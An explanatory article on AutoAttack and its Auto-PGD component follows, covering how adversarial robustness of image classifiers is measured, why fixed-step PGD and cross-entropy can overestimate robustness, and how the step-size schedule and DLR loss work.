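# AutoAttack: a parameter-free ensemble of attacks for measuring adversarial robustness

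## Why measured robustness depends on the attack

AutoAttack measures how well an image classifier withstands deliberate changes to its input. It runs four attack algorithms against the classifier, always with the same settings, and counts the test images on which all four fail. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen published it in 2020, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It is still a reference test for new defenses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark".

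A classifier's accuracy is normally easy to measure by counting how many test images it labels correctly. When an adversary can alter the images, nobody can compute the accuracy exactly for a network of realistic size. Testers estimate it by attacking the network, so the result depends on how skillfully they design the attack. AutoAttack tries to remove the effect of the tester's skill on the measurement.

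### Adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, though researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score.

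An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed within an agreed limit so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The set of changes the attacker may make is the threat model. Let x be an image that the classifier g correctly puts in class c. Then, in Croce and Hein's definition, a second image z is an adversarial example for x if

argmaxₖ gₖ(z) ≠ c and d(x, z) ≤ ε,

with every value of z still between 0 and 1. Here d is a distance and ε, the radius, is the largest distance allowed. Two distances dominate the field. The l∞ norm takes the largest change to any single value, maxᵢ |zᵢ − xᵢ|. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ)²).

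With ε = 8/255 in the l∞ norm, an attacker can change each color value in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values can change at once, each in its own direction. To a person the frog looks much the same. The classifier is robust on this photograph if it classifies every image the attacker could make this way as a frog. An l2 radius of 0.5 instead limits the combined size of the changes. The attacker can change a single color value by half its range, or spread the change evenly over the whole image, moving each value by little more than 2.

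Four datasets recur in this research. Croce and Hein used all of them, mostly at these radii:

| Dataset | Images | l∞ radius | l2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grayscale, 10 classes | 0.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | small color photographs, 10 classes | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | small color photographs, 100 classes | 8/255 | – |
| ImageNet | larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 3 |

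The radii are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, take them from earlier work, which aimed to keep the true label the same throughout the allowed set. That aim limits ε, because an attacker who may change every value by 0.5 can turn any image into a flat gray square. Real attackers don't follow such limits, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the norm-based threat model is highly limited. They defend it because it is exact enough to test, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. They also assume that the attacker knows everything about the model and its defense (the white-box setting), since the method rarely stays secret for long.

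### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. Images it misclassifies without any change also count as errors.

Checking every allowed image is impractical. Even if pixel values are limited to whole numbers, the allowed set around one CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255 can contain 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits. A smarter search uses the network's structure. Most image networks rely on ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the tester knew which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to a linear function and the search would be easy, but n units give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known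 method is therefore guaranteed to finish in time polynomial in the size of the network, and finding one would settle the P versus NP problem. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the smallest successful change to within a logarithmic factor, unless P equals NP.

The solver of Katz and colleagues could skip many of the cases, and it handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLU units each. Tools have improved a good deal since then, but in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) still needed 1,311 hours to check the CIFAR-10 networks from a single training method. They used a radius of only 2/255 and a cut-off of 1,000 seconds per image, and the networks were small ones that special training had made easier to verify.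 *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still calls neural network verification an open problem.

Robust accuracy can still be bounded. An attack is an algorithm that searches the allowed set for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the altered image. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because a better search might have succeeded. The share of images still classified correctly after the attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

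The share of images certified as safe is a lower bound on what *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls true robust accuracy, while the share that survives an attack is an upper bound. The certifying method computes a range that is sure to contain every output the network could give on the allowed set. If the correct class scores highest throughout that range, the image is provably safe. The range is usually wider than it needs to be, so an image that fails this test may still be safe. If an attack breaks 55 images out of 100 and a certificate covers 20, true robust accuracy is between 20% and 45%.

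Occasionally, the certified lower bound on robust accuracy is close to the upper bound found by an attack. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's re-test, the certified bound was 93.32% and AutoAttack's upper bound was 93.96%. But its designers had trained it for certification. On networks trained without that aim, certified bounds are often far too low, so Croce and colleagues leave them off their leaderboard.

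Robust accuracy measured with an attack can only overestimate robustness. A poorly run attack finds fewer adversarial examples, so the defense looks stronger than it is. A robust network and a badly attacked one can produce the same number, so readers can't detect the mistake from the number alone. It doesn't help that the people who build a defense usually run the attack on it themselves. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them.

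### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), turns the search into an optimization problem. The tester picks a loss function L that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the version that most later papers adopted. For the l∞ norm it starts at a random point x₀ in the allowed set and repeats

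xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ),

where y is the correct class. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each color value, the direction in which the loss rises. Only its sign counts here, and every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. (Under the l2 norm the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.) The projection Π then returns any value that has left the allowed set to the nearest permitted one. Suppose the frog's value of 120 starts at 125 and α is 2 steps of 255. Two moves upward take it to 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128.

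The step size α is the same in every iteration. The random start moves the search away from the original image, where the gradient can be misleading, and testers often repeat the run from several starting points. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

Mądry and colleagues' results show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. One of their CIFAR-10 networks classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. On adversarial examples made using a normally trained copy of the network, its accuracy was 86.0%. All of these figures are valid upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, but reporting only the last would have made the network look almost perfectly robust.

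"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gave a reason not to look for attacks beyond projected gradient descent (PGD). When PGD was started from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, the final losses were very close together. The paper conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher losses, and it called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. The experiments supported this for the paper's own networks but could not show that PGD would work as well on others.

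### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The same paper gave the field its most durable defense. Adversarial training chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice, adversarial training attacks each batch of training images with PGD and then trains the network to label the altered images correctly. PGD finds only an approximate maximum of the loss, so the trained network is not guaranteed to be robust. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust CIFAR-10 models label 82 to 94% of unaltered images correctly, and 27 to 64% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Even compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture, the robust models are substantially less accurate on unaltered images.

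Other defenses only appeared to work, because they made the gradient useless to gradient-based attacks, an effect called gradient masking. For example, a defense may first round every color value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to the input then almost never alters the rounded image, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress, but a slightly larger change, well within ε, may fool the classifier as easily as before. Randomized defenses can also mask the gradient by making it noisy, and very deep computations can make it vanish or explode. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, for instance by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing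 the gradient. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and its claims held up. Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, or an attack with no limit on ε fails to bring accuracy to zero.

### The state of testing around 2020

By 2019, so many defenses had failed after publication that Carlini and eight colleagues wrote guidelines for testing them. Several of the nine had broken defenses themselves. They ask researchers to state a precise threat model and then try seriously to break their own defense with an adaptive attack, which is one designed for that specific defense. They argue that existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because people tuned those settings on older defenses. They recommend trying different step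 sizes, starting from random points, including at least one attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of iterations to check whether the attack succeeds on more images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a gradient attack generally converges within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but they cite work in which even a million were necessary. They also warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that following it blindly would probably do harm.

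In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defenses whose authors had run adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. The original authors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs an attack fitted to it by hand.

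Researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could still evaluate their defenses poorly. Croce and Hein thought this was because no protocol worked reliably by itself, so the attack had to be tuned for each new defense. They built AutoAttack to need no tuning and proposed it as the minimum test for any new defense, while saying outright that it was not the ultimate attack. Their position conflicts less with the guidelines than it seems to, because a fixed test can catch careless tuning but doesn't replace an expert's close study of a particular defense.

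### What Croce and Hein found wrong with PGD

They first addressed the fixed step size. A fixed step does not guarantee that the search converges even on convex problems, the easiest kind, and on neural networks the result depends heavily on the step size chosen. The best value also differs between classifiers, so an author who copies it from an earlier paper may unknowingly run a weak attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* still uses a fixed step of ε/10 in the 20- and 100-iteration PGD runs it reports beside its AutoAttack figures.

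PGD also doesn't adjust its steps to its budget, whether that is 20 iterations or 1,000, and the loss typically levels off after a few iterations. Mądry and colleagues had taken this plateau as a sign that PGD was finding close to the highest loss possible. Croce and Hein showed that a better step-size schedule reaches a higher loss on the same networks, so PGD itself was partly responsible for the plateau. This also means that the number of iterations, which papers often cite as proof of a strong attack, is weak evidence of strength once the loss has leveled off.

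The third fault is that PGD never checks whether the loss is still rising, so it cannot shorten its step when it overshoots a peak or return to the best point it has passed. Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, sets its step size based on its iteration budget and its progress. They also found a separate weakness in the cross-entropy loss, which can cause gradient masking even when the defense does not.

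Repairing PGD would still leave testers relying on one kind of attack. Croce and Hein observed that most papers used PGD alone or weaker relatives such as FGSM. Attacks that use the same gradient of the same loss tend to fail on the same models for the same reason, so running many of them adds little. Using different kinds of attack can help even when none of them fails outright, because they may break different images. If one attack breaks images 1 to 50 out of a hundred and another breaks images 11 to 60, each gives a robust accuracy of 50%. Counting an image as broken when either attack succeeds gives 40%.

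## How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

Like PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD) searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of a loss and projecting back into the allowed set. It differs mainly in its step size. APGD starts with very long steps, checks at set iterations whether the loss is rising often enough, and halves the step size if it isn't. Croce and Hein think of the long steps as exploring the whole allowed set and the short ones as exploiting the best region found so far.

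### A single iteration

Let f be the loss, xₖ the altered image after k steps and η the current step size. In the l∞ norm, each iteration of APGD computes

zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇f(xₖ)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + (1 − α) · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ), with α = 0.75.

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three quarters of the way to z, then adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum. The first iteration has no previous move, so it is a plain PGD step.

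The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. At ε = 8/255, that is 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The frog's color value of 120 can lie anywhere from 112 to 128, so a plain step of 16 levels always takes it to one end of the range. If the value starts at 125 and the gradient points up, then down, then up again, PGD with this step size moves it to 128, 112 and back to 128. APGD also moves it to 128 first. Its second step moves the value three quarters of the way down to 112, then adds a quarter of the previous rise of 3, giving 116.75. The third step takes it to about 122.4. Fractions are allowed because the attack treats color values as continuous. Momentum dampens the swings, and Croce and Hein added it because the early steps are so long that they wanted each step to still influence the next.

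APGD also keeps the image with the highest loss so far. Torchattacks, an open-source Python library that includes the algorithm, separately stores any image that the classifier gets wrong during the attack. The two can differ because, under cross-entropy, a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. For example, if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two others 0.30 each, it classifies the image correctly with a loss of 0.92. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, it misclassifies the image with a loss of 0.80.

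### The checkpoints

APGD reviews the step size only at certain iterations, the checkpoints. If N is the total number of iterations, the checkpoints are at wⱼ = ⌈pⱼN⌉, where p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

The first period takes up 22% of the budget. Each later period is shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, until the length reaches a floor of 6%. With 100 iterations, the periods last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 steps:

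| Checkpoint | Steps since the last checkpoint | Rises in loss needed to keep the step size | Step size in pixel levels if APGD halves it every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 1/4 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 1/8 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 1/16 |

Eight halvings would reduce the step size from 16 levels to 1/16 of a level. The last halving would have little effect because only one iteration remains after the checkpoint at iteration 99.

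Auto-PGD sets its checkpoints as fractions of the total number of iterations, N, so a longer run keeps the large initial step size for more iterations. With N = 1,000, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220. At iteration 100, this run is still taking steps of 2ε, while a run with N = 100 has already finished its fine search. Accordingly, in Croce and Hein's plots, the loss rises more slowly when N is larger but reaches a higher final value.

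### When the step size halves

At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds.

Condition 1 is that the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint (ρ = 0.75 in the paper). At the first checkpoint, this means that Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. When steps are too long, the search keeps jumping over peaks, and the loss falls about as often as it rises. Torchattacks also halves the step size when the share is exactly 75%. In a run of 100 iterations, this only affects checkpoint 57, where keeping the step size requires at least 13 rises instead of 12.

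Condition 2 holds when the highest loss found has not improved since the last checkpoint and APGD did not halve the step size at that checkpoint. It catches cases that Condition 1 misses. For example, the loss might rise slightly for four steps and lose all the gain in the fifth, over and over. The loss rises 80% of the time, which satisfies the 75% rule, but the search makes no lasting progress. The exemption after a halving gives the shorter step at least one period before Condition 2 can apply to it.

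Croce and Hein introduced Condition 2 to stop the search from getting stuck in cycles. Once PGD with a fixed step returns to an image it has already visited, it computes the same gradient and repeats the same path forever. This tends to happen at the edge of the allowed set, where each gradient step moves the image out and the projection brings it back. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, ran PGD with a step of ε/4 for up to 1,000 iterations on twelve robust models. On eight of the models, at least half of the images that survived the attack were in a cycle within 90 iterations, so the remaining 900 or more iterations could not have changed the result for those images. Cycles are therefore at least part of the reason PGD's loss plateaus.

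When APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the version of the image with the highest loss so far. A shorter step makes the search more local, so it makes sense to continue from the best version found. Torchattacks keeps a separate step size for each image, so one image in a batch can still have a step size of 2ε while another's is down to a fraction of a pixel intensity level.

### What "parameter-free" means

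APGD has several parameters: the momentum weight of 0.75, the threshold of 0.75, the starting step of 2ε, the factor of two in each halving, and the constants 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 in the checkpoint formula. "Parameter-free" means that Croce and Hein fixed these values for every dataset, model and norm. The only free variable in the schedule is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack sets to 100 per run.

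The number of iterations still matters to anyone who runs APGD alone. Torchattacks uses 10 by default. With so few, its version of the schedule checks progress after the second step and then after every step, and it halves the step size if a single step fails to raise the loss. This search is very different from the one in AutoAttack, though a paper could correctly call either one APGD.

Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, call the three fixed numbers in the checkpoint formula "magic numbers". They used Optuna, a program that tunes parameters automatically, to search for better values on a later attack that borrows APGD's schedule. They replaced 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 with 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08. With 100 iterations, the new values put the checkpoints at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the period of long steps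 lasts almost twice as long.

The change made little difference across nine leading models, each tested with two loss functions. Compared with the old values, the new ones gave a lower robust accuracy (a stronger attack) in 14 of the 18 comparisons, but never by more than 0.22 percentage points, and in one they raised it by 0.26. So Croce and Hein's constants aren't optimal, but they appear close enough that tuning them for each defense would help a tester very little. This evidence is indirect because it comes from an attack with a different search direction.

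### APGD against PGD with a fixed step

Croce and Hein first compared PGD and APGD on four networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. Two of the networks came from Mądry and colleagues and two from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and ran APGD with limits of 25 to 1,000 iterations. APGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss at every iteration limit, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. PGD's loss leveled off below APGD's at every step size.

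Croce and Hein's larger comparison covered 43 models trained for l∞ robustness. Every attack used 100 iterations and five restarts per image. They tested six versions of PGD, with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. They ran the experiment with each of three losses: cross-entropy, the margin loss (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one) and the DLR loss, which divides the margin loss by a gap between logits. The averages below are for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which was most often the best of the six versions.

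| Loss | Models, out of 43, on which APGD beat all six PGD versions | Average robust accuracy, PGD | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Adding six l2 models brings the totals to 36, 42 and 39 out of 49.

The counts are a hard test for APGD because they compare it with the best of six PGD versions on each model, and finding the best version requires running all six, with six times the computation. The averages need more care because a few unusual defenses strongly influence them. Ten of the 43 models account for about four fifths or more of APGD's advantage with the DLR loss. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, APGD with cross-entropy was only 0.02 to 0.72 points below the best PGD version.

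A later experiment by another group found gaps of a similar size. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran both methods for 100 iterations on 15 CIFAR-10 models, with PGD's step fixed at ε/4. APGD gave the lower robust accuracy on all 15, by an average of 0.23 points with cross-entropy and 0.49 with DLR. (Their PGD runs started from the original image and their APGD runs from a random point, so the step size was not the only difference.)

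APGD improves on PGD by a fraction of a point when PGD's step size is already good, and by far more when it is bad. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from Shafahi and colleagues was 44.45% under PGD without momentum with a step of ε/10, 48.83% with a step of 2ε, and 43.30% under APGD. The best step size for PGD varied between models, and nobody can know it in advance.

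Researchers still sometimes choose poor step sizes by hand. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) revisits an earlier result in which PGD had looked weaker than the one-step FGSM on tabular cybersecurity data. A reviewer found this odd because PGD is a repeated version of FGSM. The cause was the hand-set step size of 0.01, which gave the weakest attack of all the values tested. With step sizes of 0.05 and above, PGD matched and then surpassed FGSM. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) had already adapted APGD's step-size rule to tabular data, keeping the starting step of 2ε and the halving at checkpoints.

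### Where a very large step wins

At least one PGD version outperformed APGD on 11 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, six with the margin loss and eight with DLR. Some of these differences were tiny. With the margin and DLR losses, PGD was better by more than one point only on models where a step size of 2ε worked better than all the smaller ones. On most other models, 2ε was clearly the worst choice.

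Zhang and Wang's 2019 defense, for example, trains on adversarial examples made by a method called feature scattering. With cross-entropy loss, its robust accuracy was 67.38% under PGD without momentum and with a step of ε/10, 57.31% under the same attack with a step of 2ε, and 62.03% under APGD. Croce and Hein think that defenses like this probably reshape the loss surface so that following the gradient uphill no longer works well. PGD with a step of 2ε hardly follows the gradient uphill, because every step moves each color value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range. The attack therefore jumps between corners of the allowed set. Croce and Hein call this an "informed random search", and on an obstructed surface it can find adversarial examples that following the gradient in smaller steps would miss.

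APGD also starts with steps of 2ε, but it probably loses here because of its schedule. The loss rises and falls erratically on a surface like this, so fewer than 75% of the steps raise it, and APGD halves the step size at the first checkpoint. This ends the random search on a surface where it is useful. Momentum probably hurts as well, because it keeps the image away from the corners. PGD with momentum and a step of 2ε measured 61.15% on the same defense, nearly four points worse than PGD without momentum.

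These defeats matter little for AutoAttack as a whole. The full ensemble reduced the feature-scattering defense's robust accuracy to 36.64%, far lower than any version of PGD had. Croce and Hein say FAB, another of the four attacks, is less affected by this kind of obstruction. But a tester who runs only APGD with cross-entropy can still overestimate robustness by 25 percentage points.

### Later changes to the schedule

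The halving rule has remained a good default. *AttackBench* (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found APGD and its targeted version among the strongest in the l∞ norm. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes the schedule in its 2020 form, with a starting step of 2ε and two phases. Researchers have built stronger single attacks since 2020, but most of the improvement seems to have come from changes to the loss and the step direction, and little from changes to the step size.

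Doldo and colleagues write that PGD with a fixed step is often a more powerful attack than APGD. They tested both on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, with 500 iterations per image for each method. On four of the models, robust accuracy was 7 to 11 points higher under APGD than under PGD, which would make APGD a much weaker attack. One of the four is a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, for which they report 69.35% under APGD. Croce and Hein had measured 61.47% on that network with the same loss and number of iterations, and Antoniou and colleagues got 61.74% with a single run of 100 iterations. Doldo and colleagues' result is more likely due to an error in how they set up APGD than to a weakness in the algorithm. On the other three models, the two methods were at most 1.23 points apart, and APGD was the stronger attack on two.

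One criticism of the 2020 comparison is that its PGD runs may have wasted many of their iterations in cycles. A fairer comparison would use a version of PGD that jumps to a new random start as soon as it detects a cycle. In a test, this change lowered robust accuracy under PGD by at most 0.34 points. That is about the size of APGD's lead on ordinary robust networks, so some of the lead could come from wasted iterations in PGD.

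The clearest improvement on APGD leaves its schedule alone. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept the starting step, the checkpoints and both halving conditions, and changed only the direction of the search. Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), moves along the sign of

sₖ = ∇f(xₖ) + βₖ · sₖ₋₁,

where sₖ₋₁ is the previous direction and the weight βₖ depends on how much the gradient has changed since the last step. APGD always blends in a quarter of its last move, whereas ACG recomputes the weight every time, and it can be large or even negative. This makes the search range more widely. After a halving, ACG also restores the direction that led to the best image, while APGD restores only the image.

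With the margin loss, 100 iterations and five restarts, ACG found adversarial examples for more images than APGD did on 63 of 64 robust models. On the 17 CIFAR-100 models among them, its lead was mostly between 0.2 and 1 percentage point. A single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three quarters of the 64 models, with nearly the same computation per iteration. APGD's success rate rose quickly and then almost stopped rising, while ACG was still finding new adversarial examples late in the run. Since both attacks use the same step-size rule, the rule can't be the main reason APGD stalls.

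Other researchers have dropped the progress checks and fixed the whole schedule in advance, often as a cosine curve that falls smoothly from 2ε to zero. The Probability Margin Attack of Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, uses two such curves in a row, so the step size jumps back to 2ε partway through the run. Halfway along a cosine curve, the step size is ε for every image, whereas APGD's step size at iteration 50 of 100 can be 2ε, ε or ε/2, depending on how the search for that image has gone.

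Antoniou and colleagues' results suggest how much a planned step-size schedule strengthens an attack. Their attack uses PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 and switches between cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR during a single run. Across the 15 CIFAR-10 models, switching losses lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.1 points compared with the best single loss for each model, which was enough to beat untargeted APGD on all of them. Replacing the fixed step with a schedule of two tenfold drops lowered the average by a further 0.13 points, and using a cosine schedule instead lowered it by 0.15.

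## The two loss functions: cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio

AutoAttack runs APGD with two losses, cross-entropy (CE) and the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The gradient depends on the loss, and a good step size doesn't help if the gradient gives no useful direction. Croce and Hein designed DLR because an attack with cross-entropy can fail on a network just because its logits are large.

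### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

Let zᵢ be the logit for class i and y the correct class. The network turns logits into probabilities with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss and its gradient with respect to the image are

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

Following this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises each wrong logit in proportion to that class's probability. When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every weight in the formula is close to 0.

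Under the l∞ norm, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of 10⁻³⁰ works as well as a gradient of 10. PGD fails when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Take a three-class network with logits 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Multiplying all the logits by 100 lowers the runner-up's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Most networks run in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0. Every weight in the gradient is then zero, so the gradient's sign is zero and PGD leaves the image where it started.

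Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, report that the whole gradient vanishes when the correct logit leads by about 103 in single precision, 17 in half precision and 744 in double precision. In single precision, part of the gradient vanishes earlier, at a lead of about 17, because p_y rounds to exactly 1. The term that lowers the correct logit is then zero, and only the small terms that raise the wrong logits remain.

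Multiplying the logits by a positive number doesn't change a network's decisions, because the largest logit stays the largest. The rescaled network therefore has the same adversarial examples and robust accuracy as the original, but PGD with cross-entropy may make one appear fragile and the other almost invulnerable. Croce and Hein pointed this out a year earlier in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB.

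AutoAttack tests how the scale of the logits affects cross-entropy attacks, using a published CIFAR-10 defense by Atzmon and colleagues. The test divided the defense's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack hardly worked. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much lower and far more accurate estimate of robustness. The gradients vanished because the network's top logit leads by more than 103 on most images, as Yu and Xu measured. The lead is often in the thousands, so double precision would not have helped.

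Testing with cross-entropy alone can make a network look much more robust than it is. The network from Atzmon and colleagues labels 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Even APGD with five restarts only lowered that to 78.94% when it used cross-entropy, while the full AutoAttack ensemble lowered it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, close to the AutoAttack result, but anyone who tested their network with standard PGD would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

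### The margin loss and DLR

The obvious repair is to leave out the exponentials. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss from 2017, also called the CW loss, is

margin = max zᵢ − z_y, taken over the wrong classes i.

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Xie and colleagues observe that it equals log p_max − log p_y, where p_max is the highest wrong-class probability. This is ordinary cross-entropy plus a term that pulls towards the most probable wrong class, and the troublesome sum of exponentials cancels out.

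The margin loss still grows with the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their DLR loss removes the dependence altogether. With the logits sorted so that z_π1 ≥ z_π2 ≥ z_π3 and so on,

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3), with the maximum again over the wrong classes.

Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences in DLR unchanged, and multiplying every logit by α > 0 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so DLR stays the same in both cases. For logits 5, 3 and 1, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying these logits by 1,000 gives −2,000/4,000 = −0.5 again, but reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.14 to zero. On a correctly classified image, DLR lies between −1 and 0.

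Croce and Hein say that the denominator, besides cancelling the scale, favors images where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them, which biases the search towards changing the decision. If the correct class has a logit of 5, the runner-up 3 and the third class 1, the loss rises at a rate of 1/4 as the runner-up's logit rises, and at 1/8 as either of the other two falls. The attack therefore puts equal weight on lowering the third logit and lowering the correct one. If the third logit is 2.9 instead of 1, the rates are 0.48 for raising the runner-up, 0.45 for lowering the third logit and only 0.02 for lowering the correct one. That seems a poor use of the step, since lowering the third logit does nothing to fool the classifier.

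DLR needs at least three classes, because a two-class network has no third logit.

### Comparing the losses on the 2020 models

Croce and Hein also compared the three losses using their PGD and APGD runs on the 43 l∞ models, taking the better of the two methods' results for each loss. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The largest gap was on one of Wang and Zhang's two networks, where the lowest robust accuracy was 56.71% with the margin loss and 35.15% with DLR. On the network of Atzmon and colleagues, the margin loss gave a robust accuracy about 4.4 points lower than DLR and slightly lower than the whole AutoAttack ensemble.

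DLR's 21-point advantage over the margin loss on Wang and Zhang's network must come from the different direction of its gradient, not from its invariance to scale. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies the margin loss's gradient by the same constant, so a step that uses only the gradient's sign doesn't change. Unless the rescaling is extreme, PGD with the margin loss therefore follows the same path on the original and rescaled networks.

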